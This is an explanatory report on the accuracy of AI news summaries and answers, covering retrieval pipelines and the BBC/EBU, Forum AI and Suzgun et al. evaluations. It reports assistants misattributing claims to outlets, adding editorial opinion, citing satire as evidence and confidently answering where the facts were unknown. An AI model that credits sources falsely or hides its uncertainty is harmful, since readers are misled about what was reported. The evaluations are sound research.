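# How faithfully AI systems summarize and attribute the news

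## How AI systems turn news reports into summaries and answers

In AI news summarization, a language model (a program that produces text) takes in one or more news reports and writes a shorter text, which many people will read instead of the reports. The summary may misstate a report, credit it to an outlet that never ran it, or include things that nobody reported. Journalists and computer scientists have tested the main products for these errors, and their results depend a good deal on which product they tested and what they counted as an error.

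### The products and their readers

People encounter AI versions of the news in four main places. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Grok and Perplexity, are chatbots that answer questions in prose, usually after searching the web. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the links on a search page, and its AI Mode lets people search through conversation. Phones and news apps show AI-written alerts and headlines that reduce a story or a group of notifications to one line. Aggregators, which gather stories from many outlets into one feed, can add an AI digest of those stories. Some news organizations also publish AI-written bullet points above their own articles.

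Few people so far get their news from chatbots. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the annual Digital News Report from Oxford's Reuters Institute, reports that 10% of people across the countries surveyed do so in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is also higher among the most intensive news readers (18%) than among people who check the news once a day (7%), so chatbots seem mostly to be adding to an existing news habit.

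Across 45 markets, more of these users ask a chatbot follow-up questions about a story (42%) than use it to get the latest news (35%). They also ask for summaries (34%) and ask whether a news source is reliable (33%).

Another Reuters Institute survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, found a similar figure for chatbots and a much larger one for AI text that people come across without seeking it. The survey covers nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina. Simon (2026), one of its researchers, summarizes the findings in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% of people now use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Across all nine countries, 57% had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. The 57% includes answers on every subject, so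 it doesn't show how many people saw AI answers about news. It also depends on people noticing that an answer was AI-generated.

Google's own numbers have the same limitation because they cover searches of all kinds. Its June 2026 post *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports over 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews and over one billion of AI Mode. AI Overviews appear without users having to choose them. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says users cannot turn the feature off, although they can apply a filter after searching to see only links. The page also warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes."

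### From web page to cited answer

In an invented example, a local newspaper called the Westmouth Gazette reports that the town council has voted to close a swimming pool, and the next morning someone asks an AI assistant about it.

A crawler has to visit the Gazette's page before the question arrives. Crawlers are programs that go from page to page and copy what they find, and a publisher can tell them to keep out through a file on its site called robots.txt. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs several. GPTBot gathers text that may go into training future models, and OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results. Publishers can set rules for each one separately, so the Gazette can ask OpenAI not to train on its archive and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. If it blocks the search crawler, its pages will not feature in those answers, though ChatGPT may still show a bare link to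 the site. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when a user's question requires it, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to these visits because a person initiated them.

The search engine then adds the page to its index, a catalog that it can search quickly. To be used in AI Overviews, a page must be in Google's ordinary index and eligible to appear in search results with a snippet, the short extract under a result. The site must also be switched on for AI features, a setting that Google began testing in June 2026 with some website owners in Britain. Google promises that opting out will not affect a site's ranking in other search results. Even if the Gazette opts out, the system can still use another outlet's rewrite of its report.

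The system turns the question into search queries, often several at a time, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. A question about the pool might produce separate queries on the council's vote, the budget and other pools nearby. A follow-up question such as "When does that happen?" doesn't work as a search until the system adds the pool and the closure from earlier in the conversation.

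Google also has to decide whether to show an AI Overview at all. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google's stated policy is to show one where it adds something to the ordinary results and confidence in its quality is high, and to hold it back on sensitive or fast-changing topics. Google does not publish the thresholds. When Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026, an Overview appeared for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The Reuters Institute also found that Google turns Overviews off for some breaking-news searches and shows a row of original reports, but that searches for the background to the same events can still bring one up. So a reader who asks why Westmouth is closing its pool is more likely to get an Overview than one who types "Westmouth pool."

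Next the system ranks the pages it has found and picks some to use. In the pool example, these might include the Gazette's report, a regional paper's shorter version, the council's own notice, and a story from last year about an earlier threat of closure. Google relies on its main ranking systems for this step, and Xu and colleagues describe AI Overviews as the product of those systems and a custom version of Gemini, Google's language model. Each assistant does this in its own way, and most of the details are secret. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested search, ranking and writing as one system, because the combination determines what a user receives. With any such test, outsiders have to infer which step caused an error.

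The system then gives the model text from the selected pages, along with the question and the company's standing instructions. Engineers call the whole method retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Depending on the system, the model may receive a full article or only the passages that seem relevant. An important qualification can appear as late as the ninth paragraph of a news story, and the model can't take it into account if it doesn't receive that paragraph.

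The model then writes the answer a fragment at a time, each one a likely continuation of everything before it, including the retrieved text. The retrieved text strongly influences the answer, but in an ordinary system the answer can also include things that aren't in the retrieved pages, because the model draws on its training too. Training on a huge body of text adjusts a very large set of numbers, loosely called the model's memory. From these numbers the model can reproduce a great deal about the world without looking anything up, but they hold nothing about events after training ends. All the models that Suzgun and colleagues tested had finished training before the two weeks of news in the study, so for anything truly new the systems had to search or guess.

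In practice, models mix the two kinds of knowledge. A model given the Gazette's report may add the mayor's name, which the report left out, because the name was common in its training data. If Westmouth has since elected someone else, the name is out of date, and nothing in the answer shows that it came from training rather than the report. An assistant that answers without searching relies only on its training, and its reply can read just as smoothly.

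The last step attaches citations, the links or numbered references offered as evidence for a claim. Some systems have the model insert them as it writes, while others match finished sentences to pages afterward. Xu and colleagues write that AI Overviews are designed to let readers trace every claim to a specific retrieved page. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reported in November that Google had added a document for website owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. It covers how Google chooses the links, how it checks them and the responses, and what publishers can do when an Overview misattributes their work. Whatever the method, the system itself adds the link, so a link beside a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from that page.

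Alerts and bullet-point summaries skip most of this process. The software already has the article, or just the text of a notification, and passes it directly to the model. It cannot pick the wrong page because it does not search, but the model may have very little text to work from.

### What can be right or wrong in a summary

Suppose the Gazette's whole report runs as follows:

> Westmouth town council voted on Tuesday to close the Dock Street swimming pool. Seven members voted in favor and four against. The closure will save the town $400,000 a year.

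Suppose also that the reporter misread the budget and the true saving is $240,000, but the rest of the report is correct. The report does not mention that the pool opened in 1968. A system might write any of these five summaries, each with a link to the Gazette's report.

| Summary | Agrees with the report? | News claim true? | Credits the outlet that ran it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westmouth council has voted to close the Dock Street pool. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
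| Closing the Dock Street pool will save Westmouth $400,000 a year. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Westmouth council has voted to keep the Dock Street pool open. | No | No | Yes |
| Westmouth council has voted to close the Dock Street pool, which opened in 1968. | Not on the date | Yes | Yes |
| The Coast Herald reports that Westmouth council has voted to close the Dock Street pool. | Yes | Yes | No |

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, the report or page it draws on, even if the source is wrong. It is factually accurate if what it states is true, whether or not the source supports it. The $400,000 summary is faithful but inaccurate because it repeats the Gazette's mistake. The summary with the opening date is accurate, but nothing in the report supports the date. Writers on AI often call such an addition a hallucination, but they also use the word for false statements, so it helps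 to check which meaning they intend.

Attribution means saying who reported or said something, in words or by a link. A citation is narrower, meaning only the link or reference offered as evidence. A summary can link to the right report but name the wrong newspaper, as the Coast Herald summary does. This is a misattribution, which means crediting a claim to someone who did not make it. Strictly, the summary that says the pool is staying open is also a misattribution, because it contradicts the Gazette while linking to it. A reader who trusts the link will conclude that the Gazette got the story wrong.

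Naming the source can keep a sentence accurate even if the reported claim is wrong. "The Gazette reports that the closure will save $400,000" is true because the Gazette did report it, and a reader who doubts the figure knows where it came from. Summaries that drop "the Gazette reports that" present one newspaper's claim as fact.

To find unsupported claims, Xu and colleagues split an Overview into single checkable statements and compare each with the pages cited for it. They count a statement as unsupported if the page contradicts it or does not address it. By that standard, the opening date is unsupported even though it is true, and the false $400,000 figure counts as supported. The researchers can compare a claim only with the page text they collected, so some claims may count as unsupported because the relevant passage did not load.

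A checker who compares the five summaries only with the report will accept the false saving and reject the true opening date, while one who checks only the facts will do the opposite. Neither will notice that a summary credits the wrong newspaper. The errors also arise at different stages, so a single error rate would not show whether the original report, the search, the writing or the credit needs correcting.

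## What journalists found when they rated assistants' answers

In 2025, public broadcasters twice had their own journalists grade AI assistants' answers about the news. The BBC published the first study in February, and as far as it knew, nobody had used journalists in this way before. It worked on the second, in October, with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters in Europe and beyond. The October study's main finding was that 45% of answers had a significant problem. That figure counts bad links and missing background as well as wrong facts.

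### How the journalists graded the answers

For the first study, the BBC based 100 questions on topics people had been searching for on Google, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?" and "Is vaping bad for you?" In December 2024 its researchers put them to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, each time asking the assistant to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks these assistants from its website but lifted the blocks for the test. Forty-five BBC journalists then rated 362 answers on subjects they covered. In many cases the rater had written one of the articles the assistant cited. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 51% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 91%.

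The second study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. All used the same 30 core questions, translated where necessary, and some added questions of local interest. The core questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, the broadcasters put them to the free versions of the same four assistants. After the organizers removed refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody had time to rate, 2,709 rated answers to the core questions remained. The results below are for those answers, except where local questions are specified.

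Raters graded each answer on five criteria. For accuracy, they checked names, numbers, dates and the description of events, and answered a separate question about quotations. In an answer to Czech Radio, Perplexity wrongly described surrogacy as prohibited under Czech law, which neither forbids nor expressly allows it. For sourcing, raters checked whether the pages an assistant cited supported its claims, and they counted an answer with no direct link as a significant failure.

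The other three criteria took more judgment. Raters checked whether an answer separated opinion from fact. Copilot failed to do so when it repeated the White House's account of how it had set its tariffs as if it were undisputed. Raters also looked for editorialization, which the EBU defines as adding a point of view that the cited source does not contain. ChatGPT called Trump's methods for setting tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The last criterion, context, was whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information to avoid being misled. ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

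For each criterion, a rater could choose "no issues," "some issues," "significant issues" or "don't know." On accuracy, "some issues" meant minor mistakes that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant mistakes that could. Raters did not know which assistant had written an answer, and they judged it by the facts on the day it was written.

### What the ratings add up to

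The EBU's 45% figure covers answers with a significant issue on at least one of the five criteria. Including minor issues raises the share to 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Confusion of opinion with fact affected 6%, as did editorialization, which the raters checked for only in answers that drew on their own broadcaster's work.

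The published counts also show how each assistant did. The table's facts column excludes quotations, so its overall figure is 17% rather than 20%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

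Gemini's share of answers with a significant issue was twice as high as any other assistant's, but it did slightly better than the other three on factual accuracy. Most of its problems were with sourcing. It often gave no links, or credited a broadcaster without linking to it. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing issue falls from 31% to 18%.

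Copilot was weakest at providing context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's answers being the shortest of the four assistants'. A short answer can be accurate but still omit information the reader needs.

The EBU compared how often each question led to answers with significant issues, leaving out problems with sourcing. "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had the highest rate, at 48%, followed by questions about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake (47%), the reasons for the US bombing of Yemen (46%) and Trump's method of calculating tariffs (46%). Some of these stories had changed from week to week, and others involved detailed figures or long chains of events. Rates were also high for questions that called for a judgment, such as whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator (40%).

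The assistants did best on "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?", but 9% of answers still had a significant issue with their content, even though the one-word answer had been public for years. Compared with other questions, they also did fairly well on where Elon Musk is from (14%) and why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space (16%).

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 times, or about 0.5%, including local questions, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Some of the broadcasters' raters complained that the assistants filled gaps with confident explanations where a journalist would have written that nobody yet knew.

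### One answer with several faults

On June 4, 2025, Radio France asked Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France sources. The EBU prints a translation of the reply, which is two short paragraphs long.

The first paragraph of Gemini's answer cited Radio France for the allegation that Musk had made the salute. As evidence, it quoted a joke about Musk having an erection in his right arm, from a satirical radio segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts." The answer did not say that this was satire. Its link led to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, which contained none of this information. Gemini also added words to one of the lines it quoted.

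In the second paragraph, Gemini asserted that the gesture was part of Musk's appeals to white supremacists, antisemites and conspiracy theorists, naming a Wikipedia page as its source but not linking to it. Wikipedia attributed that claim to "some media outlets" and cited an article in Le Monde. To find out who had made the accusation, a reader would have had to find the Wikipedia page, follow its footnote and pay to read the article.

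The Radio France evaluator found "zero context, nothing" in the answer and worried that Gemini was using the broadcaster's name to pass on false information. Fixing the link would not have repaired the answer, because the joke would still be there as evidence and readers would still not know whose opinion the second paragraph contained.

All of this counts once in the 45%, the same as an answer whose only fault is a missing link. The figure is the share of answers that had a serious problem, so it doesn't show how bad each answer was.

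### Whether the assistants improved between the two rounds

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results give a rough measure of change. The EBU report compares the 362 answers from the first round with 237 from the second, including answers to the BBC's local questions. The share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, context problems from 22% to 13%, and opinion presented as fact from 12% to 3%.

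The overall drop of 14 points is too large to attribute to chance with samples of this size, but the six-point drop in accuracy problems could be due to chance. Changes in accuracy were also uneven. Gemini's rate of accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25% and Copilot also improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

Two changes between the rounds make the trend harder to read. The BBC first tested paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second study used free ones. If the paid versions were better, the true improvement was larger than it looks. But the second set of questions was probably somewhat easier. The organizers had to choose it further ahead because they were coordinating 22 broadcasters, so it included fewer questions about breaking stories, which are especially hard for assistants.

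### Weak points in the design

Every question in both studies began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources, because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants handled their own journalism. Most people presumably don't make this request, and it may have caused some of the faults. The EBU suspects that it led Gemini to write phrases such as "according to CBC News" without using anything from CBC. If so, ordinary users would see fewer of these false attributions than the raters did.

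Other choices made the test easier than everyday use. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted those blocks for the study. The organizers picked questions that as many broadcasters as possible had covered, and they did not try to trick the assistants. The study can't show whether these advantages outweighed the effect of the opening request. Asking the same questions without that request would help determine this.

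The raters also worked for the organizations whose journalism the assistants were using. They knew the stories well, so they could spot subtle distortions that an outsider would miss. But their employers compete with AI companies for readers and want more control over how those companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names kept raters from favoring one assistant over another, but it did not correct for any general dislike of AI answers.

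Rater bias matters more for some criteria than others. It has little effect on whether a rater finds a number on a cited page, because that is easy to check. It can affect ratings of context and editorialization more. For example, when ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps in the fight against climate change," many readers wouldn't have noticed a problem, but Dutch evaluators objected that "positive" is a value judgment.

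The EBU study had some protection against overly harsh grading. Each broadcaster's project team checked every "significant" rating to see that the rater had given evidence and classified the problem correctly, and the central team then checked them again. These checks would catch false alarms better than serious errors that a rater had rated as minor. In the first round, the BBC ran a small test of whether different raters gave the same answer the same grade, and found only moderate agreement.

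Differences in how strictly journalists rated answers may also explain some of the gap between broadcasters. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reported 53%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and the assistants may work better in some languages than in others, so the EBU warns against using these figures to rank countries.

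The figures also reflect free assistants as they were in the early summer of 2025, so they can't establish how often today's assistants fail. During the test, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. By the time the results came out in October 2025, ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.

### How often human journalists get things wrong

Neither study asked the raters to grade anything written by a person. If the organizers had mixed in short explanatory articles from news websites, with all the names removed, strict editors would probably have objected to something in many of those too. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how alarmed to be that 81% of the assistants' answers had some issue.

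Surveys of American newspapers suggest that the figure for human journalists would be well above zero. Since a 1936 study by Mitchell Charnley, researchers have used much the same method. They send published articles to people who appear in them and ask what the paper got wrong. In the largest survey, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent out 4,800 articles from 14 newspapers, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006). Maier's 2005 paper compares the results with those of seven earlier surveys, in a table that Jonathan Stray reproduces on his website. Maier's respondents reported errors in 61% of 3,287 stories, with an average of 1.36 errors per story. In the earlier surveys, 41% to 60% of stories had errors.

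Slate reported that another of Maier's studies counted only objective errors, and people with firsthand knowledge of the events still found at least one in about half of the stories.

The nearest equivalent in the EBU data is the share of answers with any factual inaccuracy, minor or significant. It was 48% based on the published counts, again excluding quotations. Assistants and newspapers therefore scored about the same on this measure, but this doesn't show that they are equally reliable. Maier relied on the word of people in the stories, who may have had their own reasons to complain. The newspaper surveys are also at least two decades old, and a full news story generally contains more facts to get wrong than a chatbot's answer.

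An assistant that summarizes the news can repeat the journalists' errors and add its own. A rater who compares the answer with the published report will see only the added errors, and would miss a mistake like the Gazette's $400,000 saving. Some of the newspaper's errors therefore remain in the assistant's answers, in addition to those the raters found.

The EBU's reply to the comparison is that news organizations also make these mistakes but have procedures for correcting them. Maier's findings weaken that defense a good deal, since by Slate's account fewer than 2% of the flawed stories (23 of 1,220) led to a published correction. Still, a newspaper can print a correction where all its readers may see it. The BBC pointed out in its first report that AI assistants had no mechanism for correcting an answer.

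### Forum AI's test before the US midterms

Journalists told the EBU that checking a single answer with the BBC and EBU method could take several hours, and the EBU concluded that regular testing would need a faster method. No new round of testing seems to have followed in the first half of 2026. In July, the EBU called at a UN event in Geneva for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of AI-generated news, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 results.

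Forum AI, an American startup, used AI models to grade the answers, which avoided the labor of grading them by hand. Its chief executive and co-founder is Campbell Brown, who used to run news partnerships at Meta. The company published its first results in May 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections. According to *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI put 3,136 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects.

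Its most striking claim is that 90% of answers to questions about the midterms failed. An answer fails if it contains a factual error, clearly leans toward one party or cites a state-controlled foreign outlet. Only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to a Bloomberg story carried in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), so more than half of all the election answers failed without getting any fact wrong.

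Across all subjects, about 30% of answers had at least one factual error, ranging from about 9% for ChatGPT to 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Some errors were serious. One Gemini answer gave the rise in Affordable Care Act health insurance premiums in Arkansas as 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Others were as small as a share price that was off by a few dollars. Forum AI counts both kinds, so its 30% should be compared with the EBU's 48% for inaccuracies of any size, not its 20% for significant ones. Even then, the questions, the judges and two of the four chatbots were different, so the lower figure does not prove that assistants have improved.

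Answers that cited good sources could still be wrong. Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet four in ten of its answers contained an error. Forum AI found more generally that the answers with the most impressive-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual mistakes.

Nearly a quarter of all answers failed the test for political neutrality. Failures by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. In one test, the researchers gave each chatbot two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either.

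The reliability of all these numbers depends on the graders. No expert read all 12,542 responses, although Forum AI's announcement calls them "expert-judged." Former officials, economists, journalists and others from both parties helped write the criteria. According to Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, the experts also tried the criteria out on real answers, and the company revised the wording where they disagreed. It then adjusted its model judges, the language models that do the grading, until they matched the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

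The model and the experts differ on the remaining judgments, about one in seven. Those differences probably don't explain the gap between ChatGPT's 9% and Grok's 43%, unless the judges make different mistakes with different chatbots. ChatGPT's 9% is less certain than the gap. If the judges differ from experts at a similar rate on factual errors, the disagreements could outnumber the errors they reported for ChatGPT, and its true rate might be noticeably higher or lower.

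Brown told Bloomberg that outside testing matters because AI companies are otherwise "grading their own homework." Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing political views evenly. OpenAI, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, did not comment for the story.

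## Whether the system finds the right report

Ratings like the EBU's measure faults in the finished answer, but some of those faults come from the search. A model that receives the wrong page can summarize it accurately and still give the reader a wrong answer.

In the Westmouth pool example, the search may find nothing useful, perhaps because the Gazette published its report only minutes ago. It may find a related story, such as last year's report on an earlier threat of closure, with different figures. Or the model may answer from its out-of-date training and tell the user that the pool is open as usual.

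Because assistants seldom decline to answer, as the EBU found, a failed search is likely to end in a guess.

### Answers from memory

The EBU's raters found that three assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death. Francis died on April 21, 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on May 8. On May 28, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle, in Swedish, that Francis was the current leader of the Catholic Church. Gemini gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS the same answer on May 29. Copilot gave it on May 30, but added that Francis had died on April 21.

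The three answers probably went wrong for different reasons. Gemini cited nothing and referred the user to the NOS website for articles about Francis, so it was most likely relying on training text from before the pope's death. ChatGPT cited pages, but one was Wikipedia's entry on Yle, which has nothing to do with the question. The request to use Yle sources may have led the search there. Copilot cited a sensible page, Dutch Wikipedia's article on Francis, and gave the correct date of death, but still called him the current pope. Its search seems to have worked, and the model failed to conclude that he was no longer pope.

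Outdated information was among the most common accuracy problems in the study. ChatGPT's answers to DW still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as the head of NATO. A month after Portugal's May 2025 vote, RTP asked Copilot who had won the legislative elections, and Copilot described the 2024 election.

An old page can produce the same kind of mistake. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A reader would have to open the link to discover the article's age. Searching more often would not have helped, because Copilot had already found a page and needed to check its date.

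Names from training data still appear in more recent answers. In its 2026 test, Forum AI found that Claude credited two quotations about Democrats' campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR, the American public radio network, had attributed them to his daughter, Adelita Grijalva. His name probably appeared much more often than hers in Claude's training text.

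### Two weeks of BBC news

To measure how often a system finds the right report, a researcher has to know which report that is, so Suzgun and colleagues started with the reports and built questions from them. Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the models tested, turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions a day in the original language, for a total of 2,100 questions.

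Each question asked for a detail, such as which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Ideally, a person would need the article to answer it. The four wrong options resembled the right answer but, for example, gave a slightly different number or credited a statement to the wrong person. Six chatbots answered each question on the day of the report, with web search on.

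| Chatbot | All six services | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

These are high scores for news that was hours old. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes in English, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The chatbots still differ enough for a user to notice. Gemini 3 Flash got about one in 22 questions wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. Gemini's lead over Grok means little, because it is less than one point and its own questions may have been easier for it.

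People don't usually give a chatbot five answers to choose from, though. On April 6, Suzgun and colleagues ran a day's questions both with and without the options. Accuracy was 87% with the options and 70% or 71% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by about 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 11, although the Gemini figure leaves out two of the languages. The chatbots ranked in the same order either way.

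So the scores in the table are better read as an upper limit. When the systems had no options to choose from, about three answers in ten failed. The share that would have misled someone may be lower, because the judges also marked a reply as wrong if the system said it could not find the answer, which would often be the best reply available in an everyday conversation.

The choice of the BBC also affects the scores in both directions. Search engines index it well, so a small local paper like the Gazette would probably be harder to find. But the BBC also restricts AI crawlers, which puts companies that respect its rules at a disadvantage. A chatbot could get full marks by finding the same fact somewhere else, and most had to do so. The researchers had no time to ask people the same questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

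### What caused the wrong answers

The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort these into eight types.

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The search found a relevant page with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but garbled its final choice |
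| Inference override | 8.2% | The model's own reasoning or prior belief replaced what the page stated |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model had the right page and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave old information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model lost a qualifier, such as "proposed" |

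The first two types both come from the search and together account for 71.5% of the errors. Simply misreading the right page accounts for 49 errors in 12,600 answers.

One question was about when a councillor in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting. The answer, according to the BBC, was after 5 p.m. Gemini 3 Pro apparently found no report that gave the time, so it worked one out. The lockdown had begun at 1:20 p.m. and the school had held people inside for "more than two hours," so Gemini chose 3:30 p.m. from the options. The arithmetic was reasonable, but the councillor had waited much longer than that for news.

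GPT-5 relied on related articles instead of the right report when it answered a question about a flood in Morocco. The right report, from BBC Arabic, said that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the city of Ksar el-Kebir. GPT-5 found two articles that put the number at 50,000, perhaps from an earlier stage of the evacuation. The answer options did not include 50,000, which was a strong hint that these were the wrong articles, but GPT-5 still chose 10,000.

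Source divergence is hard to interpret because the test treats the BBC's version as correct. The BBC reported that 125 million people watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show. Gemini 3 Pro found several outlets that reported 135 million and others that reported 128.2 million, which they credited to the ratings company Nielsen. It also found an average audience of 124.9 million for the whole game. It answered 135 million, which the test marked wrong. That answer probably was wrong, but the BBC seems to have reported the audience for the game instead of the halftime show. The test measures faithfulness to the BBC more than factual accuracy, and some of the 490 answers in this category may have been true.

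The labels are also uncertain. All three judges agreed on just over half of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36%. For the remaining 141, the researchers used a preset order of priority to choose the label. The paper is inconsistent about which versions of two of the judges were used, and it has no human labels to compare with the judges' labels. The six-point difference between retrieval failure and source divergence is therefore unreliable, especially since the two categories overlap. But their combined share is so large that it would probably remain large even if many of the labels were wrong.

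A better model, not just a better search engine, could avoid some of the errors that the table assigns to retrieval, because the model in these products often writes the search queries and chooses which results to use.

The researchers also repeated the US and Canada questions with web search off. Accuracy dropped to between 51% and 61%, from between 89% and 97% with search. Grok's accuracy fell the most, by 46 points, as its errors rose from less than one a day to about 12 out of 25 questions. GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 points.

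Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the models got a surprising amount right about events that happened after their training. Many stories involved familiar people and long-running disputes, and the answer options also helped. A failed search is therefore harder to spot, because an assistant guessing from background knowledge will be right often enough to seem well informed.

### The gap in Hindi

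Every chatbot in the study did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. GPT-4o mini got barely half of the Hindi questions right, but the gap remains without it. The other five chatbots had a combined error rate of about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary two of the researchers wrote for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI.

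On February 9, one of the Hindi questions asked what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, while English-language shipping sources generally give 10% to 12%. GPT-5 interpreted the question correctly and replied in fluent Hindi, but it gave a figure of 10% from an English-language maritime news site, which it cited. The reply didn't mention that other sources disagreed.

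Suzgun and colleagues call replies like this "smart wrong" answers. "Wrong" may be too strong in this example, because the question did not mention the BBC and the study does not establish which percentage is correct. The harm is clearer with the local stories that caused many of the Hindi errors, such as an incident in a village or a statement by a minor official. English-language media may not have covered these at all, so a system that falls back on English pages has little chance of finding the answer.

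The results without search give some support to the view that the models' command of Hindi is not the problem. Accuracy in Hindi was near 60%, about as good as the best scores in English. Turning search on added 31 points to GPT-5's score in English but only 15 in Hindi.

It is less clear why searching helps so little in Hindi. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, although it supplied only 3.1% of the citations. But the chatbots also relied on English Wikipedia for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, and their accuracy in those languages was within about two points of their accuracy in English, so a preference for English pages can't explain the gap by itself. The researchers don't settle on a single cause, but they suggest that search engines may index pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly and may handle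 the different spellings of Indian names poorly.

The design of the test probably made the gap look somewhat bigger. BBC Hindi carries more stories about local affairs, transport and education than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every language. When the researchers compared education stories only, the gap shrank but did not close. They also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favor English results. Someone asking the same questions from Delhi might get better answers.

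### Questions that contain a mistake

All the questions so far described events correctly. Real users misremember names and mix up stories, so Suzgun and colleagues also tested questions with one false detail in each. They asked each of four chatbots 100 of these questions, based on four days of US and Canada news. They left out GPT-4o mini, which was already weak, and Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the altered questions.

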